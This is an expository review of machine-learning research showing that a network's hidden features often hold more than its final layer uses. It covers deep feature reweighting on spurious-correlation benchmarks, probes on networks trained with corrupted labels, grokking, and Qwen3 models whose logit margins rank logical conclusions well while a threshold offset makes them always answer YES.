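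5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random samples and average the weights.

Apart from the averaging, DFR is the same procedure as training a linear probe on the last hidden layer, so a network's accuracy after DFR is in effect a probe score.

The penalty matters because Waterbirds leaves only about 500 images for step 4, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer, enough to memorise those images. DFR's accuracy on the worst group was 87.7% without the penalty and 92.9% with it.

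The next table compares DFR with ordinary training and group DRO on four benchmarks. In group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues train the whole network to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst, which requires group labels for the entire training set. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Label | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
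| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% / 98.1% | 92.9% / 94.2% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | Words such as "never" | 65.9% / 82.8% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of an online comment | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% / 92.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

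DFR changes only the final layer, yet it stays within about three points of group DRO everywhere. Average accuracy falls because it reflects the training mix of groups, in which the spurious feature is useful.

A network's original accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its features. Across eight training configurations on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%. After DFR retrained the final layer, it ranged from 88.0% to 93.1%. The network that scored 24.1% had the same architecture and training images as the others but a stronger weight penalty, and retraining its final layer raised its score to 88.0%.

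How much of this is due to pretraining depends on the dataset. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.7% by fitting a readout to ImageNet features without training the encoder on Waterbirds. When they trained the encoder from scratch, DFR reached only 53.9%. So most of the features that a probe decodes from a Waterbirds network were probably there before the network was trained on Waterbirds, which weakens the benchmark as evidence that networks learn core features in spite of spurious ones. CelebA is better evidence, because ImageNet features alone gave 73.1% there, while an encoder trained from scratch gave 85.0%.

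### Data that the readout never had

The new readout is trained on different data from the old one. The Waterbirds training set has 56 water birds on land, 1.2% of the total. The validation set has 133, and after balancing they make up a quarter of the examples. In CelebA, blond men go from 0.9% of the training set to a quarter of the balanced set. The original training data contained few examples that would discourage the readout from using the background or the person's gender, whereas neither predicts the label in the balanced data. DFR's 92.9% therefore shows how well a readout can use the features when it is trained on balanced data, but isn't evidence that the network could have reached this score from its own training data.

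In a variant of the experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the encoder's training data and used them only to fit the new readout.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained without minority groups | 31.9% | 21.7% | 66.0% | 8.4% |
| Same encoder, readout refitted to balanced data | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Encoder trained on all groups, readout refitted to a balanced part of the same training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |

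Removing the minority groups from the CivilComments training data left only toxic comments that mention a demographic group and non-toxic comments that don't. A network trained on these comments had 8.4% accuracy on its worst group, but a linear probe on its features reached 66.5%.

In the last row, an encoder that had trained on the minority examples did worse on three of the four benchmarks than one that had not. This happens because an encoder gives a rare image it has already fitted different features from those it would give a new image of the same kind. A readout fitted to those same images therefore faces a distribution shift at test. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the features of the Waterbirds minority groups and found this shift only when they reused training data.

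Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) reached a similar conclusion for a different kind of shift in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. They used benchmarks with images from several domains, such as photographs and sketches, and left one domain out of training. They trained a ResNet-50 on the remaining domains, froze it, and fitted a new last layer to data from all domains, including the one left out. They call this "cheating" because a real user would not have data from the left-out domain, although the test images stayed unseen. Accuracy on that domain was roughly 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods. It was usually close to that of a network trained end to end on every domain, though the gap was about five points in a few cases.

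Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether the pretrained network had so many features that a linear classifier could fit any task with them. They ruled this out because a linear classifier trained with labelled data from the test domain performed poorly on the features of the pretrained network before fine-tuning. They conclude that ordinary training may already produce good enough features, and that the bottleneck is finding a robust linear predictor.

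Finding one without data from the new domain is harder. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose to standardise the features of each training domain e separately,

z = Σ_e^(−1/2) (φ(x) − μ_e),

where μ_e is the mean of the domain's features and Σ_e their covariance matrix, and to fit one classifier to the standardised features of all domains. For a new domain, they substitute the average of the training domains' adjustments for the unknown covariance, and they constrain the classifier so that the unknown mean should not matter. This did at least as well as earlier methods on the same features.

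### The dispute over why retraining works

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) reported in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* that retraining the readout on held-out data could greatly improve worst-group accuracy, even when only a small proportion of that data came from the worst group. They called this a "free lunch" because it only required setting aside part of the training set. The result suggests that balanced data don't fully explain the success of DFR, since if they did, retraining on data with the old imbalance should achieve nothing.

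Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) set out to explain the free lunch in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, but mostly concluded that it doesn't exist. Two of them were among the three people who made the original claim.

Experiments did not support the first proposed explanation for why refitting the readout on held-out examples helps, which was that ordinary training causes neural collapse. In neural collapse, the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards the class average. Majority groups would dominate that average and bias the readout. Held-out examples don't collapse, so a readout fitted to them might settle on the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which some theory links to good worst-group accuracy. But features did not collapse on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training.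 The refitted readout was still far from the widest-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps, and a group's margin was a poor guide to its test accuracy.

Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, independently for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data fixed. For a fair comparison, they trained the ordinary network on both sets together. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the held-out set was worse balanced. On the benchmarks in their usual form, where both sets have the same group balance, retraining either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of the original.

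They trace the earlier gains to two sources. On Waterbirds, researchers usually retrain the last layer on half of the validation set, which is designed so that each kind of bird is equally common on both backgrounds. The held-out data were therefore less unbalanced than the training data. On CelebA and CivilComments, the earlier study had sampled its training examples so that the classes were equally common. This form of class balancing can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy when used to train a whole network, and retraining the last layer reversed the loss.

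Other methods that appear to need no group labels can work by balancing the groups indirectly. For instance, automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out example i a weight proportional to exp(−γ p_i), adjusted for class size, where p_i is the probability the original network assigned to the correct label and γ controls how strongly the weight depends on p_i. The network does badly on minority examples, so they receive more weight, which makes the weighted groups more balanced.

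The newer account is more convincing because it rests on an experiment that changed the balance and little else. It also fits the theory, since fitting the same kind of function to the same mix of data should give roughly the same weights. However, in three combinations of class-balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments, a retrained readout beat every ordinary network by at least one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues suspect that the particular examples chosen for retraining played a role. They also point out that nobody has fully explained why ordinary training learns core and spurious features side by side, which retraining relies on.

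### When the encoder lacks the core feature or dilutes it

A new final layer can't use features the encoder hasn't learned. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, shows this with a four-class version of MNIST-CIFAR. The classes are car, truck, cat and dog, and each image also contains a digit. In training, one digit appears only with cars and cats, and the other only with trucks and dogs. A network can therefore classify every training image correctly by reading the digit and telling vehicles from animals, without learning how a car differs from a truck.

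Du then tested the network with every combination of digit and picture. It told vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time but named the right class only 49.2% of the time, about what one would expect if it used the digit to choose between car and truck. It called 99% of dogs cats when they appeared with the digit that had accompanied cats. DFR raised accuracy to 68.1%, compared with 87.8% for a network trained on the pictures alone. Retraining therefore closed about half of the gap, and the information needed to close the rest was probably missing from the last layer's features.

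Retraining the final layer has also fallen short on a more natural problem, the tendency of ImageNet classifiers to rely on texture more than shape. When texture and shape indicated different classes, a standard ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting the final layer to images with scrambled textures. Training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%. The final layer therefore accounts for some of the bias, but the encoder seems to account for more.

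Even without a perfect spurious feature, the encoder may hold too little of the core feature. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, argue that this depends on which feature is noisier, meaning which one disagrees with the label more often in training. Their model is a two-layer linear network that predicts a number y. Reduced to one core feature c and one spurious feature s, the training data are

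c = y − ε_core, s = y + ε_spu,

where the two noise terms are independent, with variances η²_core and η²_spu. In the test data, s has lost its connection with y and consists of ε_spu alone. The best predictor on the training data is the mixture αc + (1 − α)s, with

α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu).

The noisier a feature is, the less weight it gets. Now suppose that the encoder passes on only this mixture. A readout refitted to test data can't separate the two parts, so to give c its full weight of 1 it has to multiply everything by 1/α. This raises the weight on the useless s to (1 − α)/α, which equals η²_core/η²_spu, and the expected squared error becomes

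η²_core · (1 + η²_core/η²_spu).

The best possible error is η²_core. If the core noise has a quarter of the variance of the spurious noise, refitting gets within 25% of this optimum. If the core noise has four times the variance, the error is five times the optimum, although scaling up slightly less would reduce it. Ye and colleagues prove that the same expression is an upper bound on the error of their full model, after long enough training, whenever the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one. When the core feature is noisier, they prove a lower bound on the error that also grows with the ratio of the variances.

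Waterbirds is an easy case because the core feature, the bird, always agrees with the label, while the spurious feature, the background, disagrees 5% of the time. Ye and colleagues created harder cases by flipping some of the labels, then compared a probe on the trained encoder with a probe on the ImageNet encoder it started from. With clean labels, training on Waterbirds improved worst-group probe accuracy by 1.8 points. With 10% core noise, training reduced it by 5.5 points, and training was already harmful at 6%, just above the level of the spurious noise. In Dominoes, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12, depending on which feature was noisier. CelebA showed the same trend, but training still helped, with the gain shrinking from 2.5 points to 0.5.

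Their remedy protects part of the pretrained encoder from the labels by freezing the main directions of variation in the pretrained features, a quarter of the final features by default, and training the rest as usual. At 10% core noise on Waterbirds, a refitted readout scored 92.4% in the worst group, against 87.6% after ordinary training. Using only frozen features raised the score to 93.1%. Training an encoder on sufficiently noisy labels can therefore make its features less useful to a probe. Feature contamination, in which neurons learn to respond to core and background features together, can cause similar mixing even when the background is uncorrelated with the label.

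### Better features in earlier layers

A core feature that is weak in the last hidden layer may be stronger in an earlier one. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) fitted linear probes to every layer of publicly available networks and compared the best intermediate layer with the last hidden layer under several distribution shifts. When the probes could learn from plenty of shifted data, intermediate layers usually did better. The table shows their advantage in percentage points.

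| Shifted dataset | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with noise and other corruptions | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 with the same corruptions | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| Celebrity faces with several spurious attributes (worst group) | +6.3 | not given |

Intermediate layers often have more features than the last one, which could by itself favour a probe, but controlling for the number of features gave similar results. The advantage of probing intermediate layers is large for some ResNets and near zero for vision transformers, so it seems to depend on the architecture.

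Uselis and Oh also fitted probes to the original training data alone, so the probes had no more information about the shift than the network's readout did. Probes on intermediate layers still scored higher, by 7 points on coloured digits and 20 on CelebA. However, they chose which layer to use with a validation set from the new distribution, and someone without such data would not know which layer to pick.

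Neural collapse is one proposed reason why features from the last layer may transfer badly. It can't be the only reason, because Hill and colleagues found no collapse in ordinary training on Waterbirds or CelebA. A network may have learned the core feature in an earlier layer and discarded it by the last hidden layer, so a poor probe score there does not show that the network failed to learn it. In that case, refitting the final layer would not recover the feature.

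## Features that stay good while a network memorises wrong labels

Wrong training labels can also cause a final layer to make poor predictions from good features. A large network can fit every training label, including the wrong ones. This usually lowers its accuracy on new data, but its hidden features often degrade less.

### Training on partly shuffled labels

In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained several kinds of image classifier on corrupted labels. At corruption level p, each training image has probability p of getting a new label, drawn uniformly from the K classes. The new label can match the old one by chance, so the expected share of wrong labels is p − p/K. With ten classes, 80% corruption makes 72% of the training labels wrong. All test labels are correct.

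They trained each network until it fitted at least 99% of its training labels or had made 500 passes through the data. They did not use dropout, early stopping or other common safeguards against memorisation, so even the networks trained on clean labels score lower than usual.

*On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, a follow-up by the same two researchers, tracked test accuracy during training. It rose early, then fell as the networks fitted the wrong labels. By the end, a convolutional network (CNN) trained on MNIST digits at 80% corruption scored 28.3%, compared with 99.2% for one trained on clean labels. Since 28% of the first network's training labels were correct, it did about as well as a rule that copies the label of one similar training image.

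Alain and Bengio avoided this setting because they thought probe measurements would be "entirely meaningless". One might well expect a probe fitted to wrong labels to memorise them too.

### A probe built from the same wrong labels

Ketha and Ramaswamy built their probe, the minimum angle subspace classifier (MASC), directly from the geometry of the features, without minimising a loss.

1. Run the training images through the frozen network, collect the features at one layer, and group them by their assigned labels, right or wrong.
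2. Add the negative of every feature vector to its group, so that the group is centred on zero. Find the group's principal components and keep enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. These span a subspace for that label.
3. Project the features of a new image onto each subspace, and measure the angle between the features and each projection. Choose the label with the smallest angle.

The table gives test accuracy in percent for the networks and for MASC on its best layer. An MLP is a plain multilayer network, and AlexNet and ResNet-18 are larger convolutional networks. The last column uses a probe built from the true training labels instead.

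| Network and dataset | Network, clean labels | Network / probe, 40% corruption | Network / probe, 80% corruption | Probe from true labels, 80% corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 97.9 | 73.3 / 96.5 | 32.1 / 83.4 | 95.8 |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 56.4 | 40.4 / 50.2 | 19.7 / 32.4 | 48.4 |
| CNN, MNIST | 99.2 | 69.4 / 95.2 | 28.3 / 85.2 | 96.1 |
| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 90.7 | 61.4 / 81.9 | 25.6 / 73.9 | 79.9 |
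| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 75.0 | 46.2 / 49.0 | 18.3 / 29.3 | 43.7 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 36.8 | 20.5 / 31.4 | 3.4 / 5.0 | 15.0 |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 15.9 | 5.4 / 8.4 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80.0 | 51.5 / 62.0 | 20.0 / 43.9 | 65.8 |

At 40% corruption, the probe beat the network in every row, by 3 to 26 points, although both had the same images and wrong labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy picked the layer with the best test accuracy, which favours the probe. That could explain some of the smallest gains, but hardly those of 20 points or more.

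Except at low corruption, MASC on an untrained copy of the network also beat the trained network itself, which makes the untrained copy a tougher baseline. Probes on trained copies usually beat that baseline in at least one layer. Most of the exceptions were at 80% corruption. They include the MLP on MNIST, so its 83.4% is no better than a probe can achieve with random features.

The probes in the last column, like last layers retrained on balanced data, were built using information that the networks weren't trained on. They therefore show only how much class structure remains in the features. On CIFAR-100 with 80% label corruption, a probe built from true labels was three times as accurate as one built from corrupted labels.

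The network had much of the accuracy that MASC recovers at an earlier point in training. On MNIST, the accuracy of an MLP stopped at its best epoch stayed above 90% even at 80% label corruption, which is higher than the probe's accuracy after full training. On CIFAR-100 at 20% and 40% corruption, however, the probe was more accurate than the network at its best epoch.

### Why wrong labels need not ruin a probe

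A simpler probe shows why this is possible. Suppose the classes are equally common, and suppose an image's features don't depend on its assigned label. Let μ_c be the average feature vector of the images that truly belong to class c, and let μ̄ be the average over all images. The images labelled c are then a mixture, with average

m_c = (1 − p) μ_c + p μ̄.

If a probe scores each class by multiplying m_c with the features of a new image, the score is

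m_c · φ(x) = (1 − p) μ_c · φ(x) + p μ̄ · φ(x).

The second term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest. Corruption shrinks the differences between the scores, by 80% at p = 0.8, but leaves their order unchanged until p reaches 1. With a limited number of images, the averages are noisy, and noise can more easily change the order when the differences are small. This may partly explain why the probes did so poorly on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet at 80% corruption, where each class has only about 100 correctly labelled images, compared with about 1,700 in MNIST.

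Ketha and Ramaswamy tested a closely related probe that compares the directions of the features with those of the class averages. It was generally the most accurate of their probes on the CNNs.

In a real network, fitting a wrong label can change an image's features. To test how much they had changed, Ketha and Ramaswamy used MASC to relabel the training images. For the CNN on MNIST at 60% corruption, MASC gave 88% of the mislabelled images their true label. For the MLP on CIFAR-10, it corrected only 1%, even though its accuracy on test images was 14 points higher than the network's. The encoder may have moved the mislabelled images towards their wrong classes while still encoding new images normally. The probe could also explain the low correction rate, because each mislabelled image helped to define the subspace for its wrong label and so tends to lie close to that subspace.

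### Copying a linear probe into the final layer

MASC isn't a linear probe. Its choice is the label whose principal components p₁ to p_k give the largest value of

(p₁ · φ(x))² + … + (p_k · φ(x))²,

which is quadratic in the features. The network's final layer can't compute this, so MASC leaves open whether that layer could have done better. Ketha and Ramaswamy's follow-up therefore introduces a linear version called VeLPIC, short for Vector Linear Probe Intermediate-layer Classifier.

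1. Group the training features by their assigned labels and add the negatives, as in MASC.
2. Keep only the first principal component of each group, a single direction of length one.
3. Reverse that direction if the group's original features have a negative average projection on it. The result is the class vector v_c.
4. Give a new image the label with the largest v_c · φ(x).

VeLPIC was often more accurate than MASC, particularly when many labels were corrupted, so a linear function can recover much of the accuracy available from the hidden layers. Trained networks also compared better with untrained ones under VeLPIC than under MASC. When Ketha and Ramaswamy compared the best layer of each network, the trained one was more accurate in every case except AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 80% corruption.

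Ketha and Ramaswamy also fitted a standard linear probe, logistic regression, to the same features and corrupted labels. In most networks, the probe's accuracy rose and fell with the network's own accuracy in at least one or two layers. Elsewhere it often levelled off below the accuracy of MASC and VeLPIC. At high corruption and late in training, VeLPIC almost always beat the probe.

Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect that logistic regression does worse because it is fitted to reproduce the corrupted labels, whereas VeLPIC only summarises each group. This fits the calculation with class averages, in which the errors largely cancel out. A classifier that minimises a loss can use spare features to fit individual wrong labels. A low score from a standard probe may therefore reflect how the probe was fitted and understate the quality of the features.

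On the last hidden layer, VeLPIC has the same form as the readout and can replace it. Ketha and Ramaswamy set row c of W to v_c and all biases to zero. In most of the networks, this raised test accuracy throughout the later part of training, without further training or clean labels. Accuracy on the corrupted training set dropped to roughly the share of labels that were correct, as one would expect if the edited network had stopped reproducing the wrong ones.

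This is stronger evidence that the readout is at fault than the experiments with balanced data provide. The images and labels haven't changed, so the difference must come from how the weights were fitted.

The accuracy gained by replacing the final layer often shrinks if training continues. In single runs, Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the layer after 40 passes through the data, then trained for another 60 on the corrupted labels. Accuracy jumped after the replacement and in many cases then declined, though usually to a higher level than without it. The CNNs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST kept most of the gain at low and moderate corruption, but the MLP on CIFAR-10 at 80% corruption ended up less accurate than without the replacement.

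### The ResNet-18 exception

ResNet-18 is the most modern of these networks and fits the pattern least well. At 20% corruption, MASC on its best layer scored 67.1%, slightly below the network's 67.4%. At higher corruption, MASC scored much higher than the network, but according to the follow-up, its best results came from two early layers with 16,384 features each. On the first of these, MASC's accuracy hardly changed during training. At high corruption, MASC on these early layers was more accurate before any training than the network was at any epoch. Most of the apparent gain therefore probably comes from MASC learning from a large set of nearly random features.

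On all three probes, ResNet-18's later layers generalised no better than its output. Copying the VeLPIC vectors into the final layer didn't help, and at low corruption it made the network worse. Ketha and Ramaswamy don't know why ResNet-18 differs, and they didn't test transformers, so it is unclear how common repairable memorisation is in modern networks.

### Grokking and the critical dimension

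Even with correct labels, a network can memorise its training set long before it does well on new data. In this pattern, called grokking, training accuracy reaches 100% early, while test accuracy stays near chance, sometimes for thousands of passes through the data, before climbing steeply. A typical task is to predict (a + b) mod 113, the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, after training on half of the possible pairs of a and b.

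According to one theory, the features stay almost fixed until test accuracy starts to rise. Chou and colleagues tested this by tracking features and readout separately. They trained MLPs and transformers on modular addition, on combining permutations of five objects, and on finding the parity of three hidden bits among 40. All labels were correct. They fitted the linear probes to the same examples they used to train the networks.

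A probe's accuracy indicates how well the best linear classifier can do, but not how easy that classifier is to find. For this, Chou and colleagues use the critical dimension, which measures how well the separation between classes survives random projection. Let q(n) be the probability that a linear classifier can still separate the classes perfectly after a random projection of the features onto n dimensions. The critical dimension is

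N_crit = [1 − q(1)] + [1 − q(2)] + … + [1 − q(N)].

N_crit is 19 if projections onto fewer than 20 dimensions always fail and all others succeed. A lower value is better. Chou and colleagues estimate N_crit from pairs of classes, with 30 random examples from each.

The paper's illustration uses two clouds of points in a plane. Suppose the clouds are centred at +2 and −2 on the horizontal axis, with a horizontal standard deviation of 1. The best linear classifier uses only the horizontal position and is right 97.7% of the time, however far the clouds spread vertically. If the points are projected onto a line at 45 degrees, the best accuracy is 92% when the vertical standard deviation is 1, but only 58% when it is 10. A large vertical spread can therefore greatly reduce the accuracy of a classifier that points in a slightly wrong direction without affecting the best possible probe.

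In the grokking experiments, the critical dimension fell gradually. Depending on the task and architecture, 20% to 80% of its total fall on training examples came before test accuracy began to rise, compared with 5% to 50% on test examples. The features were therefore improving before test accuracy did, which counts against the theory of a sudden switch. Where the figure for test examples was near 5%, though, almost all the improvement on new examples came during or after the rise in accuracy, so in those cases the network did not already have good features that only needed a better readout.

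Chou and colleagues attribute the delay to a readout that adapts to the training examples faster than the encoder learns features that generalise. As evidence, they measure how closely the similarities between feature vectors match the classes. Under simplifying assumptions, this match predicts how quickly a new readout would start to learn. Before test accuracy rose, the match was much closer on training examples than on test examples, and the gap closed as grokking finished. Networks that didn't grok had a much smaller gap. But the measure is computed from the features, without W, so the gap could equally mean that the encoder itself was arranging training examples better than test examples.

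### When training damages the features

Delayed generalisation can also happen because training makes the features worse at first. Chou and colleagues re-examined a known example of grokking on MNIST. The network starts with weights six times their normal size and trains on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Its test accuracy eventually reaches about 80%, which is low for MNIST.

They again fitted their probe to the network's own, correctly labelled training images. Before test accuracy rose, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased, so the features were deteriorating. The gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the probe, so the readout was overfitting too. With normal starting weights and 10,000 images, both problems and the delay disappeared. That comparison changed both the starting weights and the amount of data, so it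 doesn't show which caused the damage.

Label noise can also produce epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again during a single training run. Chou and colleagues reproduced this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes, with 10% or 20% of the training images mislabelled. A linear probe on the last hidden layer was more accurate than the network on clean labels, for both training and test images. While the network's test accuracy was falling, the critical dimension rose but the probe's accuracy levelled off, so the probe score alone would not have revealed the deterioration.

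As test accuracy recovered, the features of the training images came to match the noisy labels more closely than the clean ones. Chou and colleagues conclude that the noisy labels had begun to dominate the updates to the readout. They may be right, but this doesn't explain why test accuracy improved again. Without label noise, the double descent disappeared.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ketha and Ramaswamy, who found no advantage for probes on the later layers of the same architecture. Chou and colleagues used another optimiser, many more training passes, and randomly cropped and flipped images. They may also have fitted the probe to different labels, since they report its accuracy on clean labels but don't specify whether they fitted it to clean or noisy ones. If they fitted it to clean labels, the probe had an advantage that the readout lacked. In Ketha and Ramaswamy's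 ResNet-18 at 20% corruption, switching MASC from corrupted to true labels alone turned a deficit of 0.3 points into a lead of 2.0.

### Language models that memorise wrong answers

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, looked for a similar effect in small language models trained from scratch. One model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had a wrong answer with every digit changed. It learned to reproduce almost all the wrong answers, yet it also generalised well, solving almost all new sums correctly. Its hidden states and output disagreed only on the training sums with wrong answers.

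The model first learned the correct answers to the mislabelled sums, even though it had never seen those answers. If the training data gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143, for example, the model would at first answer 5485. By step 4,000, it answered nearly all the mislabelled sums correctly, and it began to switch to the memorised wrong answers only after step 5,000.

Traces of the correct answers remained after memorisation. Du and colleagues applied the model's own final readout to the hidden states of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. At the second-to-last layer, this gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. Du and colleagues preferred the logit lens to a linear probe because it needs no training and therefore no labels. A trained probe could get about half the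 first digits right just by learning which digit goes with each pair of leading digits. The logit lens score is no higher than that, so the second-to-last layer may have held only a rough version of the sum.

For a second task, Du and colleagues did use a linear probe. The model learned facts about invented people and answered questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?". They fitted the probe to the correct answers for 80% of the mislabelled questions and tested it on the rest. It was right more than 30% of the time at one of the middle layers, compared with 5% for guessing. The model never saw these questions with the correct answers used to fit the probe, but it could have worked those answers out from the individual facts in its training text.

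Further experiments suggest that the model uses this reasoning when it recalls a wrong answer. When Du and colleagues removed linearly decodable information about the intermediate person, here Adam's mentor, the model became worse at reproducing memorised answers, although pure memorisation of the question and answer wouldn't need that information. In the addition model, they replaced the activations of individual layers with those from before memorisation. Doing this in the higher layers greatly weakened recall of the memorised answers but hardly affected new sums.

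They also trained a larger model, with the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, from scratch on addition, and again the correct answer appeared first and the memorised one later. But they never corrupted more than 10% of the answers, and they expect generalisation to collapse at high enough noise. It is an open question whether a language model's hidden states would still favour correct answers at the 60% or 80% corruption used for the image classifiers.

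## Language models whose hidden states hold answers that their outputs miss

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. The model answered YES every time, and since half the conclusions were invalid, it scored exactly 50%. However, a linear probe on the model's hidden states could tell most of the valid conclusions from the invalid ones.

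Researchers say a model has hidden knowledge when its hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones better than its outputs do. In Qwen3-0.6B, most of this information also reached the scores that the model gave to the words YES and NO, and was lost only when the model turned those scores into an answer. Most of it could therefore be recovered without a probe, although the name "hidden knowledge" suggests otherwise.

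### What the probe picked up

Villuri and colleagues took 600 valid conclusions from a collection of proofs with 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics. Each conclusion had an invalid version that differed by a single edit, usually a switch between a positive and a negative statement. They fitted the probe to 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this until they had tested it on every structure. The probe's AUC was 0.964.

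AUC, also called AUROC, is here the chance that a random valid conclusion is ranked above a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change it. Accuracy depends on the cut-off between YES and NO. At the usual cut-off, a probability of 0.5, the probe's accuracy was 89.8%.

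The probe's overall score of 0.96 partly reflects how plausible the conclusions sound. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, because many of the invalid conclusions sound odd on their own. For negated sentences, the AUC without premises was 0.933. A harder test uses invalid conclusions that keep the same words but swap the roles of the things they mention. On these, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the hidden states do also reflect whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

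### From hidden state to answer

With φ for the encoder and one row of the readout for each word, the logit margin between the two answers is

m(x) = (w_YES − w_NO) · φ(x).

When the model can answer only YES or NO, it answers YES whenever the margin m(x) is positive. The margin is linear in φ(x), like a last-layer probe, but its weights come from the model's own training. Ranking the conclusions by this margin gave an AUC of 0.887.

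The margin was also positive for all 1,200 of them. Its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, a distance that Villuri and colleagues call the threshold offset. Six invented conclusions show how an offset this large can erase a good ranking.

| Conclusion | Valid? | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 2.93 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3.9 | YES | +0.97 | YES |
| B | Yes | 3.3 | YES | +0.37 | YES |
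| C | No | 3.1 | YES | +0.17 | YES |
| D | Yes | 3.0 | YES | +0.07 | YES |
| E | No | 2.3 | YES | −0.63 | NO |
| F | No | 2.0 | YES | −0.93 | NO |

Pairing each of the three valid conclusions with each of the three invalid ones gives nine pairs. The valid conclusion has the larger margin in every pair except the one with D and C, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. But every margin is above zero, so the model answers YES to all six and gets three right. Subtracting 2.93 from each margin doesn't change their order but makes five of the six answers correct.

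The same subtraction raised the real model's accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single number, the threshold, on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth. The fitted threshold was about 2.93 each time.

That is close to the most a threshold could achieve. Suppose the margins of valid and invalid conclusions follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. Then

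AUC = Φ(d/√2), best accuracy = Φ(d/2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Villuri and colleagues measured d = 1.72 for the margin, which gives an AUC of 0.89 and a best accuracy of 80.5%. To get from there to the probe's 90%, one needs different weights or a different layer.

### What moves the threshold

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted threshold. On the same 1,120 questions, the offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The examples mainly moved the cut-off, as the margin's AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The order of the margins changed somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the two conditions. Letting the model write out up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins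 could, so the reasoning probably added computation.

The offset also depends on the wording of the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tried 120 combinations of five models, three phrasings, four pairs of answer words and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations whose answer words had a natural meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Each model's ranking stayed fairly stable, with margin AUC varying two to eight times less than accuracy. This stability is more informative than the correlation, because accuracy has to depend on the offset if a model's ranking is fixed.

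A threshold fitted to one phrasing therefore works less well on another. Accuracy was 77% to 83% when the threshold was transferred between two phrasings with similar offsets, and 63% to 75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations. If half the conclusions are known to be valid, the median margin can serve as the threshold without any labels, and this also gave 81.0%. A common alternative, which estimates the model's bias by replacing the content with a placeholder, reached only 55.9%.

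Before any training to give answers that people like, Qwen3-0.6B already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, while the 4B version had almost none. Such training may therefore not be the cause of constant agreement.

Larger models of the same family had different problems.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, only YES or NO allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
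| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margins above zero | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

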